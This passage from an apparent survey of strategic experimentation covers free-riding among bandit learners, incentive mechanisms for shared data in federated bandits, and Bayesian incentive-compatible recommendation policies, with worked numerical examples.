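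Suppose each try costs 1, and a good arm pays 4 half the time while a bad one never pays. Players initially think the arm is good with probability 1/2, and they value next-period rewards half as much as current ones. At belief p, a try brings in 2p immediately on average and another 0.5p from the chance to keep using a good arm, so a lone player experiments if 2.5p exceeds 1, which means p exceeds 0.4. If results are public and player 1's first try fails, the belief falls to 1/3 and nobody tries again.

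If results are private, player 2 does not know that player 1 failed and still believes the arm is good with probability 1/2, so in equilibrium player 2 tries too. Each player then reveals its result by continuing or stopping. Two tries find a good arm with probability 75%, compared with 50% for one. A planner would also stop after two failures.

A player who has failed might also continue in order to look successful. The other player would then try again, and might find a success that could benefit both. In the example, player 1 does not do this after both have tried. At a belief of 1/3, another try would have an expected total payoff of about −0.10, while stopping to see whether player 2 continues is worth about 0.17.

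At higher beliefs, a player can gain by pretending to have succeeded. If one more try persuades the other player to make one too, the first player gains a further 0.125p, and the break-even belief falls from 0.40 to 0.38. Renault and colleagues call this lower belief the encouragement cut-off. In a pure equilibrium, where nobody randomises, players cannot settle on stopping at a belief above the cut-off, because either could try once more, appear to have succeeded and gain from the other's response.

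Renault and colleagues prove that total experimentation is never lower when results are private than when they are public. They also show that experimentation must eventually end if the arm is bad. Players cannot encourage each other forever, because if they all continued regardless of their results, continuing would no longer be evidence of success, and each player's own failures would make that player pessimistic.

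The limits are tighter for pure equilibria. If the arm is bad and a planner would stop after N** failures, the players make between N** − 2 and 2N** tries. They can exceed the planner's number because each may repeat tests that have already failed for the other. In 2016, Hörner and Skrzypacz knew of no model in which strategic interaction led to too much experimentation.

These limits assume that when one player switches to the safe arm, the other infers that all of that player's earlier tries failed. Unless a good arm succeeds on almost every try, pure equilibria with such beliefs may not exist, particularly when players are very patient. When none exists, players must randomise, and only the comparison with public results still applies.

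### Talking about results

Talk can undo the effect of hiding results, even if nobody can check what players say. A player who has succeeded has no reason to lie, because it already knows which arm to use. A player who falsely announces a success persuades the other to use the risky arm for ever, whatever happens. The liar can then learn nothing from the other's behaviour, so honesty is at least as good as lying.

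In the working-paper version, Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012) use this argument to show that players who see only their own results but can talk to one another can reproduce any equilibrium that is possible with public results. But if they report every result immediately, they also free-ride as they would with public results. They can often do better by agreeing to report only after each has experimented as often as a planner would want.

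Suppose again that each try costs 1, but a good arm now pays 20 a tenth of the time. Two players choose simultaneously in each round, initially believe the arm is good with probability 0.75, and discount the next round by 10%. If every try fails, a lone player would give up after 17. With public results, the two players would make at most 18 tries between them, while a planner who treats them alike would have each try ten times, for a total of 20.

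With private results, each player learns only from its own failures during those ten rounds. After nine failures its belief is still 0.54, and the immediate expected payoff alone justifies a try whenever the belief is above 0.5. Both players are therefore willing to keep trying through the tenth round, and afterwards they tell each other whether they have had a success. If they had also seen each other's failures, their belief before the tenth round would have been only 0.31.

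This arrangement requires fairly optimistic players. For less optimistic ones, Heidhues and colleagues construct another equilibrium, which achieves the planner's outcome from any belief above the planner's stopping point if rounds are short enough. If one player stops early, the other concludes that the player who stopped must already have succeeded. The other then uses the risky arm for ever, so the player who stopped learns nothing from the other's behaviour. This deters free-riding, but the inference is strange because a player who had succeeded would have no reason to stop. Renault and colleagues rule out such beliefs, and Heidhues and colleagues call them somewhat unusual. The case for delayed reporting is therefore stronger when players start out optimistic.

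### Choosing who sees whom

In most groups, people see only some members' results. More connections spread discoveries faster, but they also give each person more reason to leave the experimenting to others. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2026) studies this trade-off in a two-period model. Each agent chooses between a safe and a risky arm, may see others' first results, and then chooses again.

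In a two-period example, two agents care equally about both periods. The safe arm pays 0. A good risky arm pays 100 half the time and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 40, while a bad one always loses 20. An agent who believes the risky arm is good with probability p expects to lose 20 − 60p by exploring it in the first period. Exploring also has a p/2 chance of revealing a good arm, which would pay an average of 40 in the second period, so this adds 20p to the expected payoff. An agent who explores alone therefore gains on average if p is above 0.25.

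If the other agent also explores and its result is visible with probability q, an agent's own success is less valuable, because the other's success may already have revealed the good arm. The value of exploring falls to 20p(1 − q/2), and both agents explore only if p is above 2/(8 − q). When results are certain to be visible (q = 1), neither agent explores if p is below 0.25, one explores if p is between 0.25 and 0.286, and both explore if p is above 0.286.

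The lower boundary does not depend on q, because a sole explorer has nobody to learn from. The upper boundary rises with q, so a better connection can turn one of two explorers into a free-rider. The table shows what happens at a belief of 0.27.

| Chance of seeing the other's result | Explorers | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.2 |
| just below 59% | 2 | 6.4 |
| just above 59% | 1 | 4.8 |
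| 100% | 1 | 7.0 |

Welfare falls by a quarter when the second agent stops exploring, and recovers only once the chance of seeing the result reaches 89%. If the result were always visible, a planner would have both agents explore, giving them a joint payoff of 8.6.

In larger groups, agents stop exploring one after another as connections increase, and welfare drops each time one stops. Manso and Pourbabaee show that these drops vanish as the population grows, if links form at random and agents see only their direct contacts' results. In very large populations of this kind, unlike in the two-agent example, more connections never lower average welfare, although at intermediate beliefs they eventually stop raising it.

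If results pass along chains of contacts, the belief needed for everyone to explore rises sharply once agents have more than one contact on average, because much of the population is then linked. For the same average, greater variation in the number of contacts lowers the belief needed, because an agent is more likely to see no success by others, which makes its own experiments more valuable.

In *An Equilibrium Model of Experimentation on Networks*, a preliminary draft, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2021) model agents who experiment over time and see their neighbours' successes but not their effort. Each agent experiments full-time until a date it chooses, then stops unless it has seen a success. If all agents see one another's successes, the group experiments only as much as one agent would alone, as in the exponential game.

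Agents can have more reason to keep experimenting when they don't all see one another directly. In one network, a core of agents sees everyone and is visible to everyone, while the outer agents see only the core. With enough outer agents, the core members stop experimenting and wait for an outer agent to succeed. They then use the arm themselves, which alerts everyone else. If the core is small enough, the total amount of information grows without limit as outer agents join, but if it is too large, the outer agents expect to learn so much from it that they experiment too little.

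Agents in sparse networks have strong reasons to experiment, but discoveries spread slowly. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found that large random networks of intermediate density achieve the highest welfare possible in any equilibrium. Agents in these networks still experiment, and discoveries spread quickly.

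## Regret when learners share data

Equilibrium payoffs depend on players' priors and on how much they discount the future. Computer scientists more often ask how fast each learner's regret grows, whatever the arms' true averages are. This lets them study many arms and standard algorithms, but they often assume how some learners behave instead of deriving it from those learners' interests.

### What a free rider gains

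A lone learner who does well on every problem has regret of at least order log t after t rounds. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020) asked how much of this regret a second learner, the free rider, can avoid by watching a self-reliant learner, which uses only its own results. They proved that the free rider's regret can stay below a constant forever if the self-reliant learner meets either of two conditions.

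One condition is that, by round t, the watched learner has very probably tried every arm at least a certain multiple of log t times. The free rider divides time into periods that double in length. At the start of each period, it picks the arm with the highest average in the watched learner's data and plays it until the period ends. If an arm has too few results, the free rider first tries that arm until it has enough.

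Suppose each arm has n results and the best arm's true average exceeds the next best by Δ. The chance that a particular worse arm looks better than the best one is at most 2e^(−nΔ²/2). If n is (1 + ε) · 2 log t / Δ², for a small ε > 0, this equals 2/t^(1+ε). A period that starts at round t lasts t rounds, so its expected loss is at most of order t^(−ε). These bounds shrink by a constant factor each period, so the total expected loss is finite. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the free rider needs about 700 results from each arm, and the watched learner bears the losses from producing them.

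The alternative condition is that, for every ε above 0, the probability that the watched learner has lost more than εt by round t falls faster than 1/t. The free rider can then choose the arm that the watched learner has chosen most often, without needing to see any rewards. If that arm is not the best, the watched learner has chosen the best arm in at most half of the rounds, so it has lost at least about Δt/2. The condition makes this so rare that the expected number of rounds in which it happens is finite. UCB meets the condition with suitable settings.

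This kind of copying can fail even when the learner's average regret is low. Jung and colleagues describe a learner who normally plays UCB but occasionally spends a long stretch playing the arm that looks worst. Each stretch is three times as long as the last but a third as likely, so each adds only a constant to the learner's expected regret, and the total grows like log T. The free rider copies the learner during these stretches, so its expected regret also grows at least like log T. A free rider who looked at the rewards would not copy the learner then.

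Any good learner produces much of the data that the first condition requires, because it must try even inferior arms on the order of log T times, as in Lai and Robbins's result. Jung and colleagues prove this for any learner whose regret is at most of order T^(1−ε) on every problem. Suppose such a learner tries a poor arm only s times. In a modified problem, each reward from this arm becomes 1 with a fixed probability 1 − p, large enough to make the arm the best. With probability at least p^s, the learner sees exactly what it saw before and still neglects the arm. If s is too small a multiple of log T, this happens often enough to violate the regret bound.

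Jung and colleagues simulated ten arms with success rates from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. One learner played UCB, and the free rider copied its most frequent choice. Averaged over 100 runs, the free rider's regret stopped growing after an initial period.

The constant depends on the gap between the arms, and with a gap of about 1/√T the free rider's regret can still be of order √T. The result also requires at least one self-reliant learner, because two learners who each copied the other's most frequent choice would learn nothing.

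Jung and colleagues left open what happens if the free rider sees only the others' choices and does not know which of them are competent. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) studies a problem of this kind, in which one learner sees the choices but not the rewards of agents with differing expertise.

### Free-riding on people with other tastes

In the linear contextual version, each learner has fixed weights, such as how much a diner cares about food and quiet. Its average reward from an arm is the weighted sum of the arm's average features. If the free rider's weights are a linear combination of other learners' weights, the same combination of their average rewards gives the free rider's average reward. For example, a diner who cares equally about food and quiet can average the results of one who cares only about food and one who cares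 only about quiet.

Jung and colleagues proved that regret is again bounded if all these learners try every arm often enough. The number of results needed is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients in the combination. In the example, both coefficients are 1/2, so the sum is 0.5. If instead one watched diner cares only about food, another gives food a weight of 1 and quiet a weight of 0.1, and the free rider cares only about quiet, the free rider must subtract the first diner's results from the second's and multiply by ten. The coefficients are then 10 and −10, and their squares sum to 200, so the free rider needs 400 times as much data for the same gap.

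The free rider must know both the others' weights and their rewards, or its regret may grow like log T. Suppose a diner dislikes a new restaurant, either because it is noisy and the diner likes quiet or because it is quiet and the diner likes noise. A free rider that doesn't know the diner's taste can't tell which, so it learns nothing from the bad evening. Seeing choices without rewards can also be uninformative. If every diner the free rider watches has a favourite that beats the new restaurant whether it is good or bad, they choose the same way in both cases, even though the new restaurant might be best for the free rider.

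### Dividing the cost of exploration

Even a planner who controls every choice has to decide who explores. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, treat this as a bargaining problem between groups, such as patients of different ages in a drug trial. Each group has access to certain arms, and its gain from sharing data is

gain = (regret if the group learned alone − regret under the shared policy) / log T,

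as T becomes large.

In a small example, groups A and B arrive equally often. Group A can use arms 1 and 2, and group B can use arms 1 and 3. Arms 1, 2 and 3 have average rewards of 0, 0.5 and 0.7, with Normal noise of variance 1. Arm 1 is the worse choice for both groups, but someone has to try it to find that out.

A group whose best arm beats arm 1 by Δ needs about 2 log T / Δ² trials of arm 1. For A this is 8 log T trials, each losing 0.5, so its regret without sharing is 4 log T. B needs about 4.1 log T trials, each losing 0.7, for a regret of 2.86 log T. If they share data, 8 log T trials are enough for both. Total regret is lowest when A makes all of them, because A loses less on each. A then gains nothing from sharing, while B avoids all of its regret.

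Baek and Farias prove that this holds in general. If one group's best available arm is worse than every other group's, that group gains nothing under any policy that minimises long-run total regret. UCB produces this outcome although it has no rule favouring B. Whenever arm 1's upper confidence bound rises above 0.5, A tries the arm and the bound falls again, so the bound almost never reaches 0.7, where B would try the arm.

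The Nash bargaining solution, proposed as a fairer division, maximises the product of the groups' gains. If B makes a share q of the trials, A gains 4q and B gains 2.86 − 5.6q, so the product is largest when q is about 0.26.

| Regret divided by log T | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Lowest total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |

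Fairness therefore raises total regret by 10% in the long run. In simulations of 3,000 rounds, Baek and Farias found an increase of 4.7%. They also measured the share of the groups' combined gain lost to fairness on random problems. When chance determined which arms each group could use, the median loss was 7% with three groups and 1.5% with 50. In deliberately lopsided problems, the median loss rose from 33% to 52% as the number of groups increased.

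### Keeping a group together without money

An unequal division of exploration can also fail because the agents assigned to explore quit. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) gives an example in which a shared algorithm picks one agent at random to do most of the exploring. That agent's regret is twice what it would be if it learned alone, so it quits as soon as it learns of its role. The algorithm then picks another agent, which also quits, and this repeats until every agent is learning alone.

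Barnea and colleagues study agents who stay for all T rounds and can withhold their results. No one can pay anyone, so the only reward for exploring is access to other agents' data. In their mechanism, called CAOS, each agent first decides whether to continue, and leaves permanently if it expects to do no better by continuing than alone. The remaining agents play the arms that a shared algorithm prescribes and tell one another which arms they played. Those who complied then report their rewards to one another, and finally forward everything they have received, so that they all have the same information.

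Under CAOS, agents reveal their arms before they exchange rewards. If the order were reversed, an agent could exploit, collect the results of the others' exploration and then leave. Instead, the others exclude such an agent before it sees their rewards. This punishment is narrower than the one in the earlier games with public results, where players could punish a shirker only by exploring less themselves.

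When all agents follow CAOS, they are in equilibrium. If m agents share a UCB algorithm for K arms and all the gaps are about Δ, each agent's regret is of order K log T / (mΔ) + K, with a leading term 1/m the size of a lone learner's. With Thompson sampling, each agent's regret is of order √(KT/m) + K, up to logarithmic factors. But the game has other equilibria, including one in which nobody shares and one in which a single agent explores and publishes its results while the rest free-ride. CAOS assumes that agents can verify one another's choices and rewards, for example through digital signatures.

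### Paying learners to upload their data

Sending data costs nothing in CAOS. In federated learning, learners called clients keep their data on their own devices, and a central server combines what they upload. Uploading uses bandwidth and may compromise privacy. Wei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivized Communication for Federated Bandits*, therefore assume that client i uploads only if

I_i ≥ D_i,

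where D_i is its cost of sharing and I_i is the value of what the server offers.

The server can offer other clients' data. Rewards in this model depend linearly on d features, and a matrix V_i summarises which combinations of features client i has tried. The determinant of V_i measures how much the client's data reveal about all the features together, and the value of new data is the proportional increase in this determinant. With one feature of fixed size, this is the proportional increase in the number of results. Fifty new results are worth 0.5 to a client who has 100 and 5 to a client who has 10, so the clients with the most data to contribute are the hardest to attract.

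Offering clients data in return for theirs can also fail. The server first assumes that every client will take part, then removes any that would lose more by sharing than they would gain from the offer. Each removal leaves less data to offer the others, so more may drop out. Wei and colleagues prove that if too few clients are willing to share for little in return, total regret over T choices by N clients can be of order d√(NT), the same as without any communication. Full sharing would reduce it to about d√T.

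The server therefore offers money as well as data. It pays enough clients to keep the pooled data, measured by the determinant, above a fraction β of what full participation would give. Each client it pays increases the data on offer, which may attract others without payment. If β is at least e^(−1/N), regret is of order d√T log T, and the clients and server exchange order N²d³ log T numbers in total. Sending every result to everyone immediately would take order d²NT.

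In a simulation with 50 clients, 5,000 choices and a sharing cost of 10 per client, lowering β from 1 to 0.3 cut total payments from 12,820 to 4,859. Regret hardly changed, while communication rose by 13%. But the protocol sends the pooled data to all clients, including those that declined to upload. A client that foresaw this would have no reason to see the pooled data as a reward for uploading its own.

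Other designs make learners pay for what they receive. *Learning with Limited Shared Information in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2025) lets agents keep their results from sensitive arms private, provided at least one agent is willing to share results from each arm. The mechanism compensates agents for what they share and charges them for what they use, so that none does worse than it would by playing UCB alone. With M agents and K arms, total regret is of order K log T + MK². The per-agent regret that grows with T therefore becomes negligible in a large group.

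In *Pay to Learn, Share to Earn* (Pavamana K J and Singh, 2026), a server sells the learners' data at a price B per purchase. A learner buys data about an arm only while it is unsure whether that arm is best, and only if the others have at least B times as many new results from the arm as the learner already has. The bound on the group's regret from choosing worse arms is proportional to min(M, B + 1) · log T, where M is the number of learners. When B = 0, the group does about as well as one learner with everybody's data, and at high prices its members learn separately.

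The server's interests may conflict with the learners'. In simulations with 50 learners, the server's profit was highest at a price of about 45. At that price, the factor in the regret bound is 46, compared with 50 for learners who share nothing, so sharing barely improves the guarantee. The model also assumes that every learner uploads every result for a small fee, so it explains who buys data but not who provides it.

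### Getting honest reports

A server that pays each client its reported cost gives clients a reason to exaggerate. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits*, remove this incentive by paying each selected client the highest cost it could have reported and still been selected. If two clients have equally useful data and costs of 3 and 5, and the server needs only one of them, it selects the client with cost 3 and pays it 5. That client would still be paid 5 if it reported 4, but would not be selected if it reported 6.

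The regret and communication bounds have the same order as before, but the server pays more than the clients' true costs. If the server needs a particular client, that client could demand any price. Wei and colleagues can rule this out by lowering β, but their guarantee requires β to approach zero as data accumulate, while their regret bound requires it to be close to 1 when there are many clients. In their simulations, a single client gained nothing by misreporting, but payments rose when many clients exaggerated together. They did not settle whether a client could profit by planning its reports over many rounds.

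These payments make clients report their costs honestly, but a client might still invent results to collect a fee without exploring. Shao and colleagues assume that agents share truthful information, and Barnea and colleagues leave misreported observations as an open problem.

Outside bandits, *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) presents mechanisms, with and without payments, in which honest reporting is at least approximately an equilibrium even if contributors can fabricate data. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how much two samples differ, so it can be used to check one contributor's data against another's. In a bandit, this check would work only for arms that several learners had tried, and learners have the least reason to try the arms the group knows least about.

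## Recommendations that agents want to follow

Learners who stay for many rounds may explore because they can use the data later, but a tourist choosing a restaurant for one evening has no such reason to explore. A principal could pay such people to explore, but payment affects who takes part. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015) point out in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* that paid medical trials may appeal more to poorer patients, which can bias the results.

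Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, introduced the standard model of a principal who steers agents using information alone. Agents arrive one at a time, choose once and leave. The principal sees every earlier choice and reward, while each agent sees only a private message. Agents know the prior, their place in line and the rule that turns past results into messages. The principal commits to this rule before anyone arrives. Kremer and colleagues had navigation apps in mind. Waze's president had acknowledged that the app sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road.

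### Why advice is enough

The principal could send ratings, selected reviews or the whole record, but it loses nothing by simply naming an arm. A rule that does this is Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) if, whenever it recommends arm a to agent t,

E[μ_a − μ_b | agent t is told to take a, and earlier agents followed their advice] ≥ 0

for every other arm b. Each agent then does best by following the advice, if earlier agents followed theirs.

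Suppose the principal uses a more elaborate set of messages. It knows the prior and its own rule, so it can work out which arm an agent would choose after each message and replace the message with the name of that arm. An agent who is told to take arm 2 now knows only that the original message was one of those after which arm 2 looked best. Since arm 2 was at least as good as arm 1 after each of these messages, it is also at least as good on average over all of them. Every agent therefore makes the same choice as before. Economists call this argument the revelation principle.

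Extra detail can even hurt the principal, because it splits one recommendation into several cases and the agent must be willing to comply in each. If the principal reveals the full record, agents go back to choosing greedily. The argument assumes that the principal can predict agents' choices, which is not true of the driver who hears traffic reports on the radio.

With two arms, it is enough to check that agents want to follow advice to take the less promising one. Suppose the prior favours arm 1, and agents told to take arm 2 expect it to be at least as good as arm 1. Agents told to take arm 1 must then expect it to be at least as good as arm 2, because expectations after the two messages average out to the prior expectations.

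### Persuading a single agent

Suppose agent 1 has tried arm 1, which gives a fixed reward, and the principal wants agent 2 to try arm 2. The principal knows that reward, but agent 2 does not. This is a case of Bayesian persuasion, a model Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. One party decides in advance what information another will receive, and the other interprets it rationally. Slivkins gives the example of a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to seek before going to a judge.

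Suppose arm 1 pays either v_L or v_H, and its reward is independent of arm 2's. Let m_1 and m_2 be the arms' prior means, with v_L < m_2 < m_1 < v_H. If the principal recommends arm 2 with probability q, agent 2's expectations of arm 1 must average out to the prior mean:

m_1 = q · E[μ_1 | told to take arm 2] + (1 − q) · E[μ_1 | told to take arm 1].

Agent 2 will follow advice to take arm 2 only if it then expects no more than m_2 from arm 1. After advice to take arm 1, it can expect at most v_H from that arm. Therefore m_1 ≤ q·m_2 + (1 − q)·v_H, which gives

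q ≤ (v_H − m_1) / (v_H − m_2).

The principal reaches this limit by recommending arm 2 whenever arm 1 paid v_L, and in just enough of the other cases to leave agent 2 indifferent between the arms. For example, suppose arm 1 is equally likely to pay 0.2 or 0.8, and m_2 is 0.4. The limit is then 0.3/0.4, or 75%. The principal recommends arm 2 every time arm 1 paid 0.2 and half the time when it paid 0.8. When agent 2 hears arm 2 recommended, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that arm 1 paid 0.2, so it expects 0.4 from either arm. If the principal disclosed arm 1's reward instead, agent 2 would try arm 2 only 50% of the time.

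This calculation assumes that indifferent agents comply. Slivkins instead assumes that they choose arm 1, so the principal can get arbitrarily close to the limit but cannot reach it.

### The best policy when rewards are fixed

In the earlier example, arm 1's reward r is uniform between 0 and 1, arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0, and under full disclosure agent 2 tries arm 2 only if r is below 0.4. With the method of Kremer and colleagues, agent 1 still takes arm 1, but the principal recommends arm 2 to agent 2 whenever r is at most 0.8, which doubles the chance that agent 2 tries it. An agent who receives this advice knows only that r lies between 0 and 0.8, so it expects 0.4 from either arm and is willing to comply. Chakarov and colleagues lower the cut-off to 0.799, so agent 2 strictly prefers to follow the advice.

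The principal may recommend arm 2 to agent 3 for either of two reasons. If r was at most 0.8, agent 2 has already tested arm 2, and the principal recommends it only if it paid 1. Weighted by its probability, agent 3's gain from this good advice is

0.4 · ∫ (1 − r) dr from 0 to 0.8 = 0.192.

If r was above 0.8, nobody has tried arm 2 and the principal uses agent 3 to test it. The expected loss from this is

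∫ (r − 0.4) dr from 0.8 to 1 = 0.10.

Agent 3 cannot tell which reason applies. It follows the advice because the gain exceeds the loss. Agents have now tried both arms, whatever the value of r, so every later agent gets the better one.

| Expected reward | No information | Full disclosure | Recommendations | Planner who can command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Agent 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
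| Agent 3 | 0.50 | 0.628 | 0.592 | 0.70 |
| Each later agent | 0.50 | 0.628 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Total regret after 1,000 rounds | 200 | 72 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

With recommendations, total expected regret stays at about 0.51 no matter how many agents arrive. If the number of agents is finite, the principal can do very slightly better by leaving arm 2 untested when r is extremely high. With 1,000 agents, the cut-off for r at agent 3 is about 0.9985.

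Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy has this form for any two arms whose fixed rewards, R_1 and R_2, are independent and continuously distributed, provided that R_1 has some chance of being below m_2. Each agent from the second onwards has a cut-off i_t, and tests arm 2 if R_1 lies between the previous agent's cut-off and its own. From agent 3 onwards, the cut-offs must satisfy

E[(R_2 − R_1) · 1{R_1 ≤ i_(t−1), R_2 > R_1}] ≥ E[(R_1 − m_2) · 1{i_(t−1) < R_1 ≤ i_t}],

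where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The left side is the gain from good advice, and the right side is the loss from being used to explore.

The principal starts with low values of R_1 because an agent who gives up a poor arm to test arm 2 loses little, so the loss an agent will tolerate covers more of these cases. The principal also explores as early as the condition allows, because a delay only makes one more agent choose without the result.

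The same condition limits the number of explorers. Averaged over all values of R_1, the loss from testing arm 2 is m_1 − m_2. Agent 2 bears none of this loss because its cut-off makes it indifferent, so later explorers bear all of it. Each of them, except perhaps the last, bears a loss equal to its gain from good advice. This gain is smallest for agent 3. If we call agent 3's gain α, the number of explorers after agent 2 is at most (m_1 − m_2)/α, rounded up. In the example, 0.10/0.192 rounds up to 1, so one more explorer is enough.

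Exploration takes longer when the prior means are further apart. Kremer and colleagues use an example with a wider range of rewards, in which arm 1's reward is uniform between −1 and 5 and arm 2's is uniform between −5 and 5. Agent 2 tests arm 2 if arm 1's reward was at most 1. The condition above then gives cut-offs of about 2.5, 3.6 and 4.5 for agents 3, 4 and 5, and agent 6 tests arm 2 in the remaining cases. In their published calculation, agent 4 is the last explorer because the calculation uses twice the true probability for agent 3's good advice.

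Agents are easier to persuade if they don't know their position in the sequence. If each considers every position equally likely, its expected reward equals the population's average, which is what the principal wants to maximise. Suppose the running example has two agents, neither of whom knows who is first, and the principal recommends what a planner would choose, starting with arm 2. Following advice to take arm 2 then lowers an agent's expected reward by 0.1 if it is first and raises it by 0.2 if it is second, so both will follow it. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, show that enough uncertainty about position can make following advice an approximate equilibrium even when agents have different priors that the principal does not know.

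### Hiding exploration when rewards are noisy

When rewards are noisy, one trial is no longer enough to reveal an arm's quality. Kremer and colleagues adapt their policy by giving the same advice to a whole block of agents and treating the block's average reward as one trial. With blocks of about T^(2/3) agents, total regret is of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. This rate only matches that of a single learner who explores on a fixed schedule.

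Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis showed how to make any bandit algorithm incentive-compatible, including the adaptive ones. The idea is to hide a small amount of exploration among many recommendations that exploit. In the version that Slivkins presents for two arms, the principal does the following:

1. It recommends arm 1 to the first N_0 agents.
2. For each later agent, with probability ε, it recommends whichever arm the bandit algorithm picks, and gives the resulting reward to the algorithm.
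3. Otherwise it recommends the arm with the higher expected reward, given the results from the initial rounds and from all earlier exploration rounds.

An agent knows ε but not whether its recommendation comes from step 2 or step 3. If ε is small enough, the recommendation is probably good enough to follow.

How small ε must be depends on G, arm 2's expected advantage over arm 1 given the principal's data. G can be positive or negative, depending on the results so far. Let G₊ be the average of G over all possible results, with negative values counted as zero. Let G₋ be the average size of G over the same results, with positive values counted as zero. The prior favours arm 1, so G₋ exceeds G₊ by m_1 − m_2.

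Advice to take arm 2 is worth following if the cases in which the principal gives it have a positive total effect. In exploitation rounds, the principal recommends arm 2 exactly when G is positive, which contributes (1 − ε)·G₊. The worst that the exploration rounds can do is to recommend arm 2 exactly when G is negative, which contributes −ε·G₋. Agents therefore comply if (1 − ε)·G₊ > ε·G₋, or

ε < G₊ / (G₊ + G₋).

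Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, G₊ + G₋ is at most 1, and any ε below G₊ is small enough. Slivkins gives a stricter bound of G₊/3.

In the running example, after one result from arm 1, G is 0.4 − r. This makes G₊ 0.08 and G₋ 0.18, so the principal can explore with probability up to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. If the principal uses arm 2 whenever it explores, agent 2 tries that arm about 58% of the time, compared with 80% under the optimal policy. The hidden-exploration rule does worse because it is as likely to explore after an excellent result from arm 1 as after a mediocre one.

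The same ε works in every later round, because new data cannot lower G₊ on average. If G is currently 0.1, new results leave it at 0.1 on average, but some may push it below zero. G₊ counts those negative values as zero, so its average is at least 0.1. If G is currently negative, G₊ is already zero and cannot fall. The principal therefore needs to check the condition only once, after the first N_0 rounds.

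The regret bound follows from comparing the two kinds of round. An exploitation round uses all the data available to the algorithm, so it loses no more on average than the algorithm's next choice would. The principal calls the algorithm once every 1/ε rounds on average, so each of the algorithm's choices accounts for about 1/ε rounds of regret. This gives

Bayesian regret over T rounds ≤ N_0 + (1/ε) · (the algorithm's expected Bayesian regret over its own rounds).

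The algorithm gets about εT rounds. If its regret over n rounds is of order √n, total regret is of order √(T/ε). Incentives therefore don't change how fast regret grows with T, although N_0 and 1/ε can be enormous for some priors.

The proof works for any bandit algorithm, so the principal can pick one with a different aim. Mansour and colleagues give the example of a planner who wants to identify the worst options so that legislation can remove them. Agents would normally avoid these options, but hidden exploration can get agents to try them and so produce the data. The reduction also works when agents differ in ways that they and the principal can both observe, such as age or stated tastes.

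The guarantee above is an average over the prior. Mansour and colleagues also designed a specific algorithm with a guarantee for every possible set of true averages. With K arms and a gap of Δ between the best and the second best, its regret is at most

c_P + c_0 · min((K/Δ) log T, √(KT log T)),

where c_0 is a universal constant and c_P depends only on the prior. Apart from c_P, this is the rate that standard algorithms achieve when nobody has to be persuaded.

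### Which priors allow exploration

For some priors, no recommendation rule can get anyone to try arm 2. Let G_n be arm 2's expected advantage over arm 1 after n results from arm 1. Slivkins proves that exploration is possible if and only if, for some n, G_n is above zero with positive probability, meaning that arm 1 can produce results bad enough to make arm 2 look better.

The condition is sufficient because the principal can set N_0 to such an n. G₊ is then positive, so a suitable ε exists.

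The condition is also necessary. Suppose that no results from arm 1 could ever make arm 2 look better. Agent 1 takes arm 1. If the first t agents have all taken arm 1, the principal's advice to the next agent can depend only on their results and on chance. An agent who is told to take arm 2 therefore expects its advantage over arm 1 to equal an average of possible values of G_t. None of these values is positive, and Slivkins assumes that indifferent agents choose arm 1, so this agent takes arm 1 too. By induction, every agent does.

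If the arms are independent, the condition is that μ_1 has some chance of being below m_2. The running example meets it, because r is below 0.4 with probability 0.4. If arm 1's reward were instead uniform between 0.5 and 1, every agent would know that arm 1 yields more than the 0.4 expected from arm 2, so no message based on arm 1's results could persuade anyone to switch. Agents would average 0.75 a round, compared with 0.85 for a planner who could test arm 2, and this loss would be permanent.

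When arms are correlated, exploration can be impossible even if arm 1 may turn out to be terrible. Suppose a driver can take a familiar route (arm 1) or the same route with an unfamiliar detour, which is expected to take longer. If the extra time the detour takes is unrelated to traffic on the rest of the route, a slow day on the familiar route gives the driver no reason to try the detour.

### Recommending an untested product

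Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study a new product, such as a film, that few people would try without a recommendation. The film is good with probability p_0. A good film is worth 1 to each viewer and a bad one 0, and watching costs each viewer c, which may be just the value of their time. If c is greater than p_0, nobody watches without further information.

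Users arrive continuously, and each chooses once whether to watch the film. As in the exponential-bandit game, only a good film produces breakthroughs, so the platform's belief p that the film is good falls until one occurs. A good film produces breakthroughs at rate λ(ρ + α), where α is the share of current users who watch and ρ represents the platform's own research.

After a breakthrough, the platform recommends the film to everyone. Before a breakthrough, it recommends the film to a randomly chosen share α of users, even though it has no evidence that the film is good. Che and Hörner call these early recommendations spam. A user who receives a recommendation cannot tell whether it is spam.

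How much the platform can over-recommend depends on the probability g that a breakthrough has already occurred. The platform's belief is 1 after a breakthrough and p otherwise, and it must average out to the prior, so g + (1 − g)p = p_0. Users will follow a recommendation if the expected gain from genuine ones is at least as large as the expected loss from the others:

g(1 − c) ≥ (1 − g) · α · (c − p).

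Substituting for g gives the largest share of users that the platform can persuade without good news:

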